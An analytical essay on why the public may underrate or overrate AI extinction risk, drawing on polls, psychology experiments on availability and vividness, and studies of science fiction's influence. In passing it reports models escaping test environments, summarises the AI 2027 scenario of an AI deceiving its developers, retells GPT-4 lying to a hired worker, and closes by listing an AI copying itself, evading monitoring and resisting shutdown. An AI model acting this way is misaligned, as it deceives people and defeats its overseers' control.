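Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings but attracted far less attention. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says one difference was that senior people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found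 such replies more shocking than the resignation.

The warnings also followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems without permission, PBS reported. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. Hajdari (2026) also mentions a new push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI. Days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

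The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First conducted online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, with 2,064 American adults. Seventeen per cent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent called it significant and 26 per cent moderate. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Forty-eight per cent thought AI was already good enough and wanted companies to pause its development, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue.

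In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took this as a sign that the public believed the industry's warnings. The poll supports a weaker conclusion, because rating a risk as moderate doesn't mean being terrified of it, and someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without being almost certain that it will. A scale with three steps for a moderate or greater risk also encourages people with no firm view to choose the middle one.

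### Can a warning work like a disaster?

A risk can become more available without a disaster. Nuclear war rose 18 points in YouGov's British survey after the invasion of Ukraine, though nobody had used a nuclear weapon. A warning is one step further from the harm than an invasion, but Coxon's resignation made a good story about a young insider who gave up a fortune, and it was much easier to remember than an argument about how AI systems acquire goals. People remembered a frightened researcher, though, and the post did little to help them picture how AI would kill anyone.

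The coverage may also have become an availability cascade, in which public discussion makes a risk easier to recall, which leads to more discussion. Journalists reported the post, then its view count, and then the poll that followed, and each report gave people another reason to talk about it.

However, the polls don't show that the resignation changed many minds. Neither Landymore nor The Express Tribune gives an earlier result for the *Politico* question, so the two thirds who saw at least a moderate risk may already have thought so in August. In the Yahoo survey eleven months earlier, a majority had already called the destruction of humanity likely. The Observatory's rise to 34 per cent also came before Coxon's post, and its report tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and that summer's incidents, and to the media attention they received.

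Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the month of alarming headlines. At the end of September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This suggests that the headlines hadn't made them gloomier about AI in general, though their views of the worst case could have changed, since the question wasn't about extinction. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October poll in which 64 per cent said the technology was moving too quickly.

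If the warnings did raise concern, that response could still be rational. The public can't inspect an unreleased model, so its builders' beliefs are useful evidence, especially when they have nothing to gain from sharing them. About half of those in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible, since people may believe an executive's warnings but doubt the executive's promises. They may also have trusted Coxon more than either the warnings or the promises.

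Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent showed what a well-informed person sincerely believed, but readers would still have needed the reasons behind it to judge whether it was right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that people had said much the same before. To the extent that the post repeated an old argument, a reader guided only by evidence should have reacted mainly to the new parts, such as the agreement of staff who still worked at Anthropic.

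Repeating the Observatory's unprompted question after the story has left the news could help to separate these explanations. If people thought of AI because news coverage had made it more available in memory, fewer should think of it once the coverage fades. If they had learned something from the warnings, AI should keep its place among the three answers.

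## Does AI's abstractness lead people to neglect it?

Some of the evidence for the neglect hypothesis comes from studies of floods. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates described people on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". They did not think it worth preparing for losses greater than those from floods they had recently lived through. Yudkowsky cites this alongside a later finding that dams and levees stopped small floods, which made people feel safe enough to drop their precautions. The rare floods that still got through then did so much damage that the yearly average rose.

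Yudkowsky concludes that people treat the small hazards they know as an upper bound and don't extrapolate from them to larger ones, including extinction. If this is right, small AI accidents may not prepare people for a large one. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a legal case may decide that AI doesn't do much more harm than that.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) gives three reasons why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The first is that people have no example to recall (the unavailability heuristic). The second is mass numbing, in which sympathy fails to grow with the number of victims and may shrink. The third is weak deterrence. The threat of lawsuits and prison normally gives companies a reason to be careful, but nobody could sue or prosecute after a catastrophe that had destroyed the courts.

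*Interplanetary Risk Regulation* applies the same three causes to space exploration. In 1969, NASA had agreed to quarantine the Apollo 11 astronauts in case they brought back microbes from the Moon. But the capsule came down in rough seas and grew hot inside, so the recovery team opened the hatch to get the men out, and the air inside escaped. According to the essay, the team put three celebrated people ahead of a very small risk to everybody on Earth. The decision alone doesn't show this, because the team may have thought dangerous Moon microbes too unlikely to justify leaving the men in a hot capsule.

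Of Wiener's three causes, only unavailability could easily explain why people rank AI below nuclear war. Mass numbing should weaken concern about nuclear war just as much. Weak deterrence doesn't depend on perception, since a company that judged the risk accurately would still have too little reason to prevent it.

### From "cannot be recalled" to "underrated"

According to the neglect argument, people estimate a danger partly by recalling examples, and they have no example of an AI catastrophe. These premises imply that people's estimates are lower than they would be with such an example, but not that they are too low, because something else may have raised them.

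Suppose the evidence supports a chance of 1 in 10,000. Someone with little idea of the answer might start from a middling guess of 1 in 100, then divide it by ten because no example comes to mind. The resulting estimate of 1 in 1,000 would still be ten times too high.

Engineers can tell which residents underestimate flood risk by comparing their expectations with records of river levels. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so anyone who claims the public underestimates that risk needs an independent argument for how high the estimate should be.

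The argument also applies to too many hazards. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener discusses the possibility that a particle accelerator accident could turn the Earth into a small lump, which nobody can recall happening either. Wiener points out that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers lower probabilities. They can't all deserve a higher place in the ranking. Unavailability might explain why people haven't thought about a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is serious.

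Wiener predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more about familiar hazards such as nuclear power. In Brauner and colleagues' German survey, however, the public rated the destruction of humanity by AI as much more likely than AI experts did. This counts against the neglect hypothesis, but not decisively, because the experts specialised in AI rather than in catastrophes.

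### Does distance make a danger abstract?

Construal level theory offers a psychological reason why AI catastrophe might seem abstract. It holds that people think about events more abstractly when the events are distant in time or space, happen to people unlike themselves, or are unlikely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think about love and well-dressed guests, but by the day before, you are thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

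Many people regard an AI catastrophe as both unlikely and some way off, so the theory predicts that they will think of it in general terms such as "loss of control". This can explain neglect only if thinking of a danger in general terms makes people less concerned about it. Both the prediction and this assumption are in doubt.

Calderon and colleagues tested the first step in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. They repeated two well-known experiments on distance in time and space, and ran similar ones on likelihood and social closeness to another person. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of various actions. Locking a door, for instance, could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house.

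The effect in the original experiment on time was large, at 0.92 standard deviations, but in the new one it was only 0.08. In the experiment on likelihood, which matters most for AI, participants chose the abstract description 4.62 times out of 9 for unlikely situations and 4.53 times for likely ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers controlled for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive.

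Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants hadn't paid attention, some translations had changed the meaning, and some attempts to create distance were weak or confusing. They reanalysed some of the data and ran a new experiment, and both showed an effect of distance in time. But another group had meanwhile repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate (*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, 2025). AI catastrophe may still seem abstract, but distance is a doubtful explanation. A simpler one is that those who warn about it often use abstract words.

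The second step has been tested longest in climate research. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence and found little support for campaigners' frequent assumption that people do little about climate change because they think of it as affecting faraway places in the distant future. Most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead them to do more. Malay Mail (2023) reported that some of the studies found people were more willing to act when they thought of the harm to distant communities.

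A later experiment shows that a message can move people without changing how distant the danger seems. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters about climate change that an AI had written as if from the future. The letters increased the parents' empathic concern but did not change how uncertain climate change seemed or how personally connected to it they felt.

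The Conversation's *Most people already think climate change is here and now* separates two claims that campaigners tend to confuse. A local example, such as the number of extremely hot days in one's own town, may be a good way to get attention, but that doesn't mean people had failed to act because the problem seemed far away. Similarly, a concrete story about AI may attract people who ignored an abstract warning, even if its abstractness wasn't why they ignored it.

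Climate change is an imperfect guide, however, because people can see some of its effects. If most people already consider it close, there is little room to make it feel closer. There might be more room to do so with AI catastrophe, so researchers need to test this directly.

### Headlines, victims and a lecture

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three online experiments took place between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in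 the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. The warnings did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this because critics often claim that talk of AI doom distracts from those harms.

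The participants thought AI much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. In a press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich described this as a distinction between "abstract scenarios and specific tangible problems". But present harms have already happened, so a person who judged purely by evidence would also rate them as more likely.

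The ratings of impact are harder to explain that way. Participants also rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened, and they gave existential risks about the same score as present harms and benefits. The cause could be mass numbing, where people can't feel that billions of deaths are much worse than a wave of job losses. It could also be the rating scale, since anyone who gave job losses 8 out of 10 could rate the end of humanity at most two points higher.

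*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a more direct test of mass numbing, led by Tabi Ward, then an honours student. In the study, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim, while the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but the stories about one victim raised it slightly more, by a statistically significant 0.06 on the study's measure. Readers also found those stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for nearly all of the difference in concern.

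The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one that hadn't come from a news report. An invented story can therefore have at least as much effect as a real one, which matters for a hazard with no real cases.

The experiment compared a victim with statistics, not with an abstract argument. Its write-up goes further and advises campaigners to avoid puzzles such as asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, and to describe billions of AIs earning money and renting more computers. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it. (The second description has no victim in it either.)

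An argument that features no victim can also move people, at least when they have chosen to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

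The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The table shows the change by how much people said they already knew about the argument, excluding one person who had heard nothing about it.

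| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least about the argument changed their minds most, which fits the neglect hypothesis. But if they had been neglecting the risk, they should have started with lower estimates than the people who knew the argument well. Instead, all the groups started at about the same level. By the end of the evening, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more, so some of them may have overshot.

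The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll of American voters in 2023. The survey had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Soares was also one of the two researchers measuring the effect of his talk.

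### The campaigners' case for concrete harms

Some campaigners have concluded that they should stop leading with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want governments to regulate AI partly because of the catastrophic risks, but argue that warnings about those risks haven't mobilised the public. They recommend talking about harm to jobs and children, because people can relate it to their own lives. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to raise public concern about AI.

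To test this, they asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would be most likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Jobs came first, followed by children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was last in every demographic group, but in the paper's results it was fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

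This is good evidence about which messages motivate people, but it doesn't show why. The messages about jobs differed from those about extinction in subject as well as concreteness. People who think job losses are much more likely than extinction would make the same choices regardless of how easily they could picture either one. A fairer test of abstractness would compare an abstract message about extinction with a concrete one.

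One result also suggests that a personal story isn't enough to make a message effective. A mental health message about someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people resist warnings of extinction: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first and third reasons are hard to reconcile. If people avoid the subject because it reminds them of their own death, it is close enough to affect them, and making it more vivid could make them avoid it more.

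They also recommend using the availability heuristic. In their view, stories of real harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, can raise AI's importance as a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". That might work, but a rise in concern produced this way wouldn't show that people had been underestimating how often such harm occurs, or that they had changed their minds about extinction.

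### Other reasons for a low ranking

A danger may still alarm people a great deal once somebody names it, even if nobody can recall an example. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the availability heuristic can lead people to overreact to a risk if examples come to mind and neglect it if none do. Dread can also make people overreact.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, argues that people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and very unlikely. They tend to focus on one and dismiss the other, so they either overreact or shrug. This would explain why the same public can look terrified of AI in one poll and indifferent in the next. But if Sandman is right, there is no more reason to call the indifferent answer the mistake than the terrified one.

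Sandman also lists several reasons people do little about extinction that don't involve being unable to recall it. They may find the danger too frightening to think about, or so unlikely that they round its chance down to zero. They may also see nothing that they or anyone else could do, or feel that preventing it isn't their job. A sense of powerlessness could explain part of the gap between belief and priority in The Argument's poll.

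Timing may matter as well. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years. Someone who expected an AI catastrophe in thirty years could sensibly give it a low rating, and might also want the government to deal with rents first. Both judgments would come from when they expect the catastrophe, rather than from its abstractness. They may be wrong about the timing, but they wouldn't learn that from a more vivid description of the danger.

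A rise in concern after a vivid description doesn't show that concern was too low before. Yudkowsky describes an experiment with business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on both flights, and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. Each policy covered everything in the one before and more, so these prices can't all be right. The students would pay more for the narrower policies, which were easier to picture, but that doesn't show whether $7.44 was too little for the whole trip or $17.19 was too much for one flight.

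Vivid descriptions can also make people feel safer. Yudkowsky warns that a detailed account of how the world will avoid a danger can create a false sense of security, even though the plan would fail if any part of it did. If a story about an AI takeover raises someone's estimate of the risk, and a story about engineers switching the AI off in time lowers it, the two changes can't both be correcting for neglect.

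A description that is hard to imagine may also make the danger seem less likely, as happened with the invented disease in Sherman and colleagues' experiment. So a low estimate after an abstract warning could be a response to the warning rather than evidence of what people thought before they read it.

### Telling neglect from disagreement

People may rank AI low because they have never pictured an AI catastrophe, or because they have considered the argument and rejected it. Comparing people who know the argument with people who don't isn't enough to show which reason applies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may have been unconcerned because they hadn't read the research, or they may have read some of it, found it unconvincing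 and stopped.

An experiment could test this better by giving everyone the same evidence and varying only how easy the catastrophe is to picture. Participants would first explain in their own words why some people expect an AI catastrophe, and say which step of the argument they reject, if any. One group would then read the argument in general terms, a second would read it with a detailed scenario that added no evidence, and a third would read an equally detailed scenario in which people noticed the problem and stopped it. Afterwards, and again a month later, everyone would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, say when it might happen and whether anyone could prevent it, and rank AI against other hazards.

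If abstractness causes neglect, the catastrophe scenario should raise estimates mostly among people who couldn't explain the argument at the start, and the rise should last. Estimates should hardly change among people who explained the argument accurately but rejected a particular step, because the scenario gives them no new reason to accept that step. If the third group's estimates fell as much as the second group's rose, people would seem to be influenced by whichever picture they were given.

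Even a lasting rise wouldn't show that the first estimates were too low. To show that, researchers would need to run the same experiment on a danger that is just as hard to recall but whose frequency is known, such as a volcanic eruption large enough to cause worldwide famine. Geologists can use the deposits left by past eruptions to estimate how often eruptions of a given size occur. If people's estimates were too low after they read a general description, and closer to the geologists' figure after they read a scenario, that would be good evidence that abstractness leads people to neglect rare catastrophes. If the scenario raised their estimates well above that figure, campaigners could no longer assume that a more vivid warning about AI would make people's estimates more accurate.

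## Does science fiction make people overrate AI risk?

Critics who think people overrate AI risk believe the public already pictures it too vividly. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, wrote in *The New York Times* that stories about killer robots were "a dangerous way to think about A.I." In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that people can learn more about themselves than about language models from tales of AI that wants to survive and seize resources. Ball thinks AI companies have taken advantage of journalists who don't know how to question them, and of a long history of stories about intelligent machines.

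The argument that science fiction makes people overrate AI risk combines three claims: that fiction has given people their picture of an AI catastrophe, that this picture makes the catastrophe seem more probable, and that people therefore worry more than the evidence justifies. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the other two.

### Where the picture comes from

Stories about artificial beings turning on humanity are older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, artificial workers rise up and exterminate humanity. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) looked at about 300 works and found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will let them live longer but fear losing their humanity, and they hope for an easier life but fear becoming obsolete. They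 hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear drifting apart from one another, and they hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn on them.

Few people think of an uprising when they hear the words "artificial intelligence". Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for their thoughts about AI. Only 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, the film's AI, which tries to exterminate humanity. Another 56 mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. The most common answers were general words such as "robots" and "computers", though some people may have got their idea of a robot from a film.

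Films are much more prominent when people have to imagine a disaster. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology, and asked them to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and then a very good one. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted at some point. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The students found good futures harder to describe and often described only robots that did the housework.

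So fiction seems to supply the mental images, at least for these students. Seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them still referred to it.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

People absorbed in a story have little attention left for arguing with it. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a child at a shopping mall. The readers who felt most absorbed tended to hold beliefs that fitted the story, and labelling it fact or fiction made little difference. But Green and Brock couldn't control who became absorbed, so some of those readers may have held such beliefs already.

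Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, which is how the conjunction fallacy arises. Yudkowsky recounts a test on professional forecasters from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the fallacy. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

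Some critics suspected that people were misreading the question, so Tversky and Kahneman also offered students $25 if a sequence they had chosen came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65 per cent bet on green-red-green-red-red-red rather than the same sequence without the opening green. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, so it was the worse bet. The mistake became much rarer when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

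The table applies this to an invented story about AI. Each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened.

| What happens next in the story | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that does research better than people | 70% | 70% |
| Its goals differ from those the company intended | 70% | 49% |
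| It passes the company's safety tests anyway | 70% | 34% |
| The company lets it design its own successor | 70% | 24% |
| The successor copies itself to other computers and nobody can shut it down | 70% | 17% |

Each added step makes the story easier to picture but less probable, so a reader who finds every step believable may think the ending is likely when it has about a one in six chance.

People who want to dismiss a risk can misuse this arithmetic too. They can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and refusing to give any step more than 90 per cent. Ten steps at 90 per cent each have a combined chance of 35 per cent. The multiplication is only correct if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and once they have, a later step may be nearly certain.

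The 17 per cent is also the chance that one particular story comes true, not the chance of an AI catastrophe. With three independent stories, each as likely as the first, the chance that at least one would come true is 42 per cent. Yudkowsky points out that extinction could happen in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of. People tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90 per cent likely, will all happen (48 per cent if they are independent). They underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10 per cent likely, will happen (52 per cent if they are independent). A film-maker has to choose one route, and audiences who find it silly have learned nothing about how likely the others are.

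The routes to an AI catastrophe probably aren't independent. If they all require an AI that people can't shut down, the total chance of catastrophe can't be higher than the chance of such an AI, however many stories anyone writes. A critic who puts the chance of such an AI at 1 per cent can therefore reject all the stories without reading them. Changing that critic's mind would take evidence about how likely such an AI is.

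### Adding up the routes

Listing the ways something could happen can raise people's estimates of how likely it is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this "unpacking effect" in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked some people what share of American deaths were from natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease (22 per cent), cancer (18 per cent) and all other natural causes (33 per cent), which add up to 73 per cent.

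The true share was above 90 per cent, so the list brought people closer to it. But Tversky and Koehler found the same effect for unnatural deaths, such as accidents and homicides. People had already overestimated those, and the list made their estimates worse.

If someone raises their estimate of AI risk after reading a list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, they may be correcting an oversight or inflating an estimate that was already too high, and the increase alone doesn't show which.

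### A forecast written as a story

The best-known detailed AI scenario of recent years is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and three colleagues in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds AIs that speed up its own research. China steals one of these AIs, and staff then discover that a later one has been deceiving them. The story has two endings from there. In one, the company races on, and AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and people survive.

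Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy" and that they weren't recommending either of its two endings. They compared the exercise to a war game, in which officers play out an invasion to discover problems they would otherwise miss, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. Readers shouldn't expect every event in the scenario to happen, just as officers don't expect a war to go exactly as their game did. The two endings make that fairly clear, but a reader may still remember the plague and forget the alternatives.

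Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. The blogger titotal went through the calculations behind its dates. One version of the forecast assumed that the length of task an AI could complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took five months, the next would take four and a half, and so on, so any number of doublings would fit into 50 months. Under this assumption, AI reaches any level of ability within a few years, almost regardless of its starting ability.

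Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but still thought progress could speed up in this way. Few readers would have looked at the disputed formula, and they could picture OpenBrain's offices without knowing that some of the dates depended on it. Titotal mainly worried that people were basing life decisions on such a model.

### What films do to opinions

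There is little evidence that films make people more afraid of AI. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", a label the law professor Gregory McNeal described as a scare tactic. Charli Carpenter replied in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, that the charge makes sense only if the label frightens people more than a neutral name does. In a first survey of 1,000 Americans, the label didn't make people more opposed to the weapons.

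Carpenter and Kevin Young ran a second test, published in 2018 and summarised in Good Authority, a political science site. They asked another 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

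Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had just been reminded of it, which suggests that the films had some influence on them. But this pattern appeared only among the most devoted fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons.

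Images from films had no clear effect by themselves either. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some people pictures of a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. Others saw household assistants, friendly robots or no pictures. Some people also read a sentence about AI's benefits, a warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both.

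The pictures made a difference only when combined with the text. Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest (2.70) among those who saw household assistants with the hopeful sentence. These groups differed in both text and pictures, so the gap of about half a point doesn't show how much the villains added. Still, the result suggests that a film may influence people more once somebody has told them what to conclude from it.

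Surveys often find that science fiction viewers are more positive about AI than other people, whereas the overrating hypothesis predicts that those who know the most science fiction will fear AI the most. In the same team's 2020 data, 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to do more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch any, according to the University of Delaware. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

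The gap may reflect who watches such films, because people who enjoy technology probably enjoy stories about it. Once Brewer and colleagues controlled for factors such as sex, education and interest in technology news, viewing was not significantly related to support for AI. Viewing also didn't predict how people's support changed over the following months.

Watching science fiction did make a difference in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans became more favourable to AI than non-viewers did. But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family became much less favourable than fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of this, since the combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's views.

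Science fiction fans may also like a technology while expecting harm from it. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were both more supportive of AI art and more likely to expect job losses. Similarly, a person who loves robots might object to arming them, which would reconcile Young and Carpenter's result with the Delaware result.

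More recent experiments with invented stories have moved feelings more reliably than policy views. In two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), one about satellites and one about science funding, people worked with an AI to write a personal story about a long-term policy risk. The risks felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But a danger can feel closer without seeming more probable. The letters in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* raised parents' empathy but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations.

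None of these studies could include a comparison group that had never heard of a robot uprising. Researchers can remind some participants of *The Terminator* or show them a picture from it, but if decades of films have raised everybody's fear of AI by the same amount, comparing those participants with the others wouldn't reveal it. The experiments on films also measured support for AI or opposition to weapons, rather than how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

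### Fiction that passes for fact

Gefter's best example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences in 2024. In his account, OpenAI's GPT-4 failed a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, then hired a person online to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The audience of *The Daily Show* gasped. Gefter calls this version "wildly misleading" and cites the transcripts of the experiment, which show researchers guiding the model through much of the task.

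Selective accounts of real experiments may be a more serious problem than films about killer robots. Audiences can discount *The Terminator* because they know it is made up, but they have no reason to discount a historian's description of an experiment, even if it leaves out details that don't fit the story. In the experiment Harari described, the machine still gave a stranger a false answer, so the corrected version is some evidence about AI, but much weaker evidence than his story implied.

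### When a resemblance becomes a reason to dismiss

Fiction could also make people underrate AI risk. The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) concedes that science fiction can be prescient but reassures readers that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". That is true, but it doesn't address concerns about AI that don't depend on the film's plot.

The students in Vicsek and Pinter's study often reasoned along these lines. Most thought that films contained some truth but exaggerated it greatly. They gave the worst outcomes a low probability and typically placed them 100 to 200 years in the future. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like film plots. This would fit with Elsey and Moss's idea that people leave AI off a list of extinction risks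 for fear of looking silly.

The interviews fit poorly with the claim that people think something is probable if they can easily imagine it. These students found disaster easier to imagine than success and still thought it less likely. But they had up to an hour to reflect. One said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind first, and that such a future seemed unlikely only after further thought. Someone answering a survey question in a few seconds might not reconsider in this way. The interviews also can't show what the students would have believed without the films.

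Yudkowsky had complained about the films from the other side of the debate in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. People who heard about advanced AI would often reply, "Oh, you mean like the Terminator movies?" He argued that a story can't serve as a forecast, because its writer has to settle every detail, while an honest forecaster spreads probability over many possibilities. A writer also chooses the details that make a good story, so even a thoughtful novel isn't a sample of likely futures.

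Yudkowsky's essay doesn't deny the risk, since he considers AI extremely dangerous. If a film isn't evidence that something will happen, it isn't evidence against it either. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. A reader in 1930 could have dismissed nuclear war as fiction because it appeared in Wells's novel.

### Fear of the wrong machine

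Fiction may also affect what people are afraid of without changing how afraid they are. According to Axios, researchers worry mainly that people will turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. An uncontrolled AI might copy itself, evade monitoring, resist shutdown, and attack power or communications networks, and it wouldn't need a body or any hatred of humans to do so.

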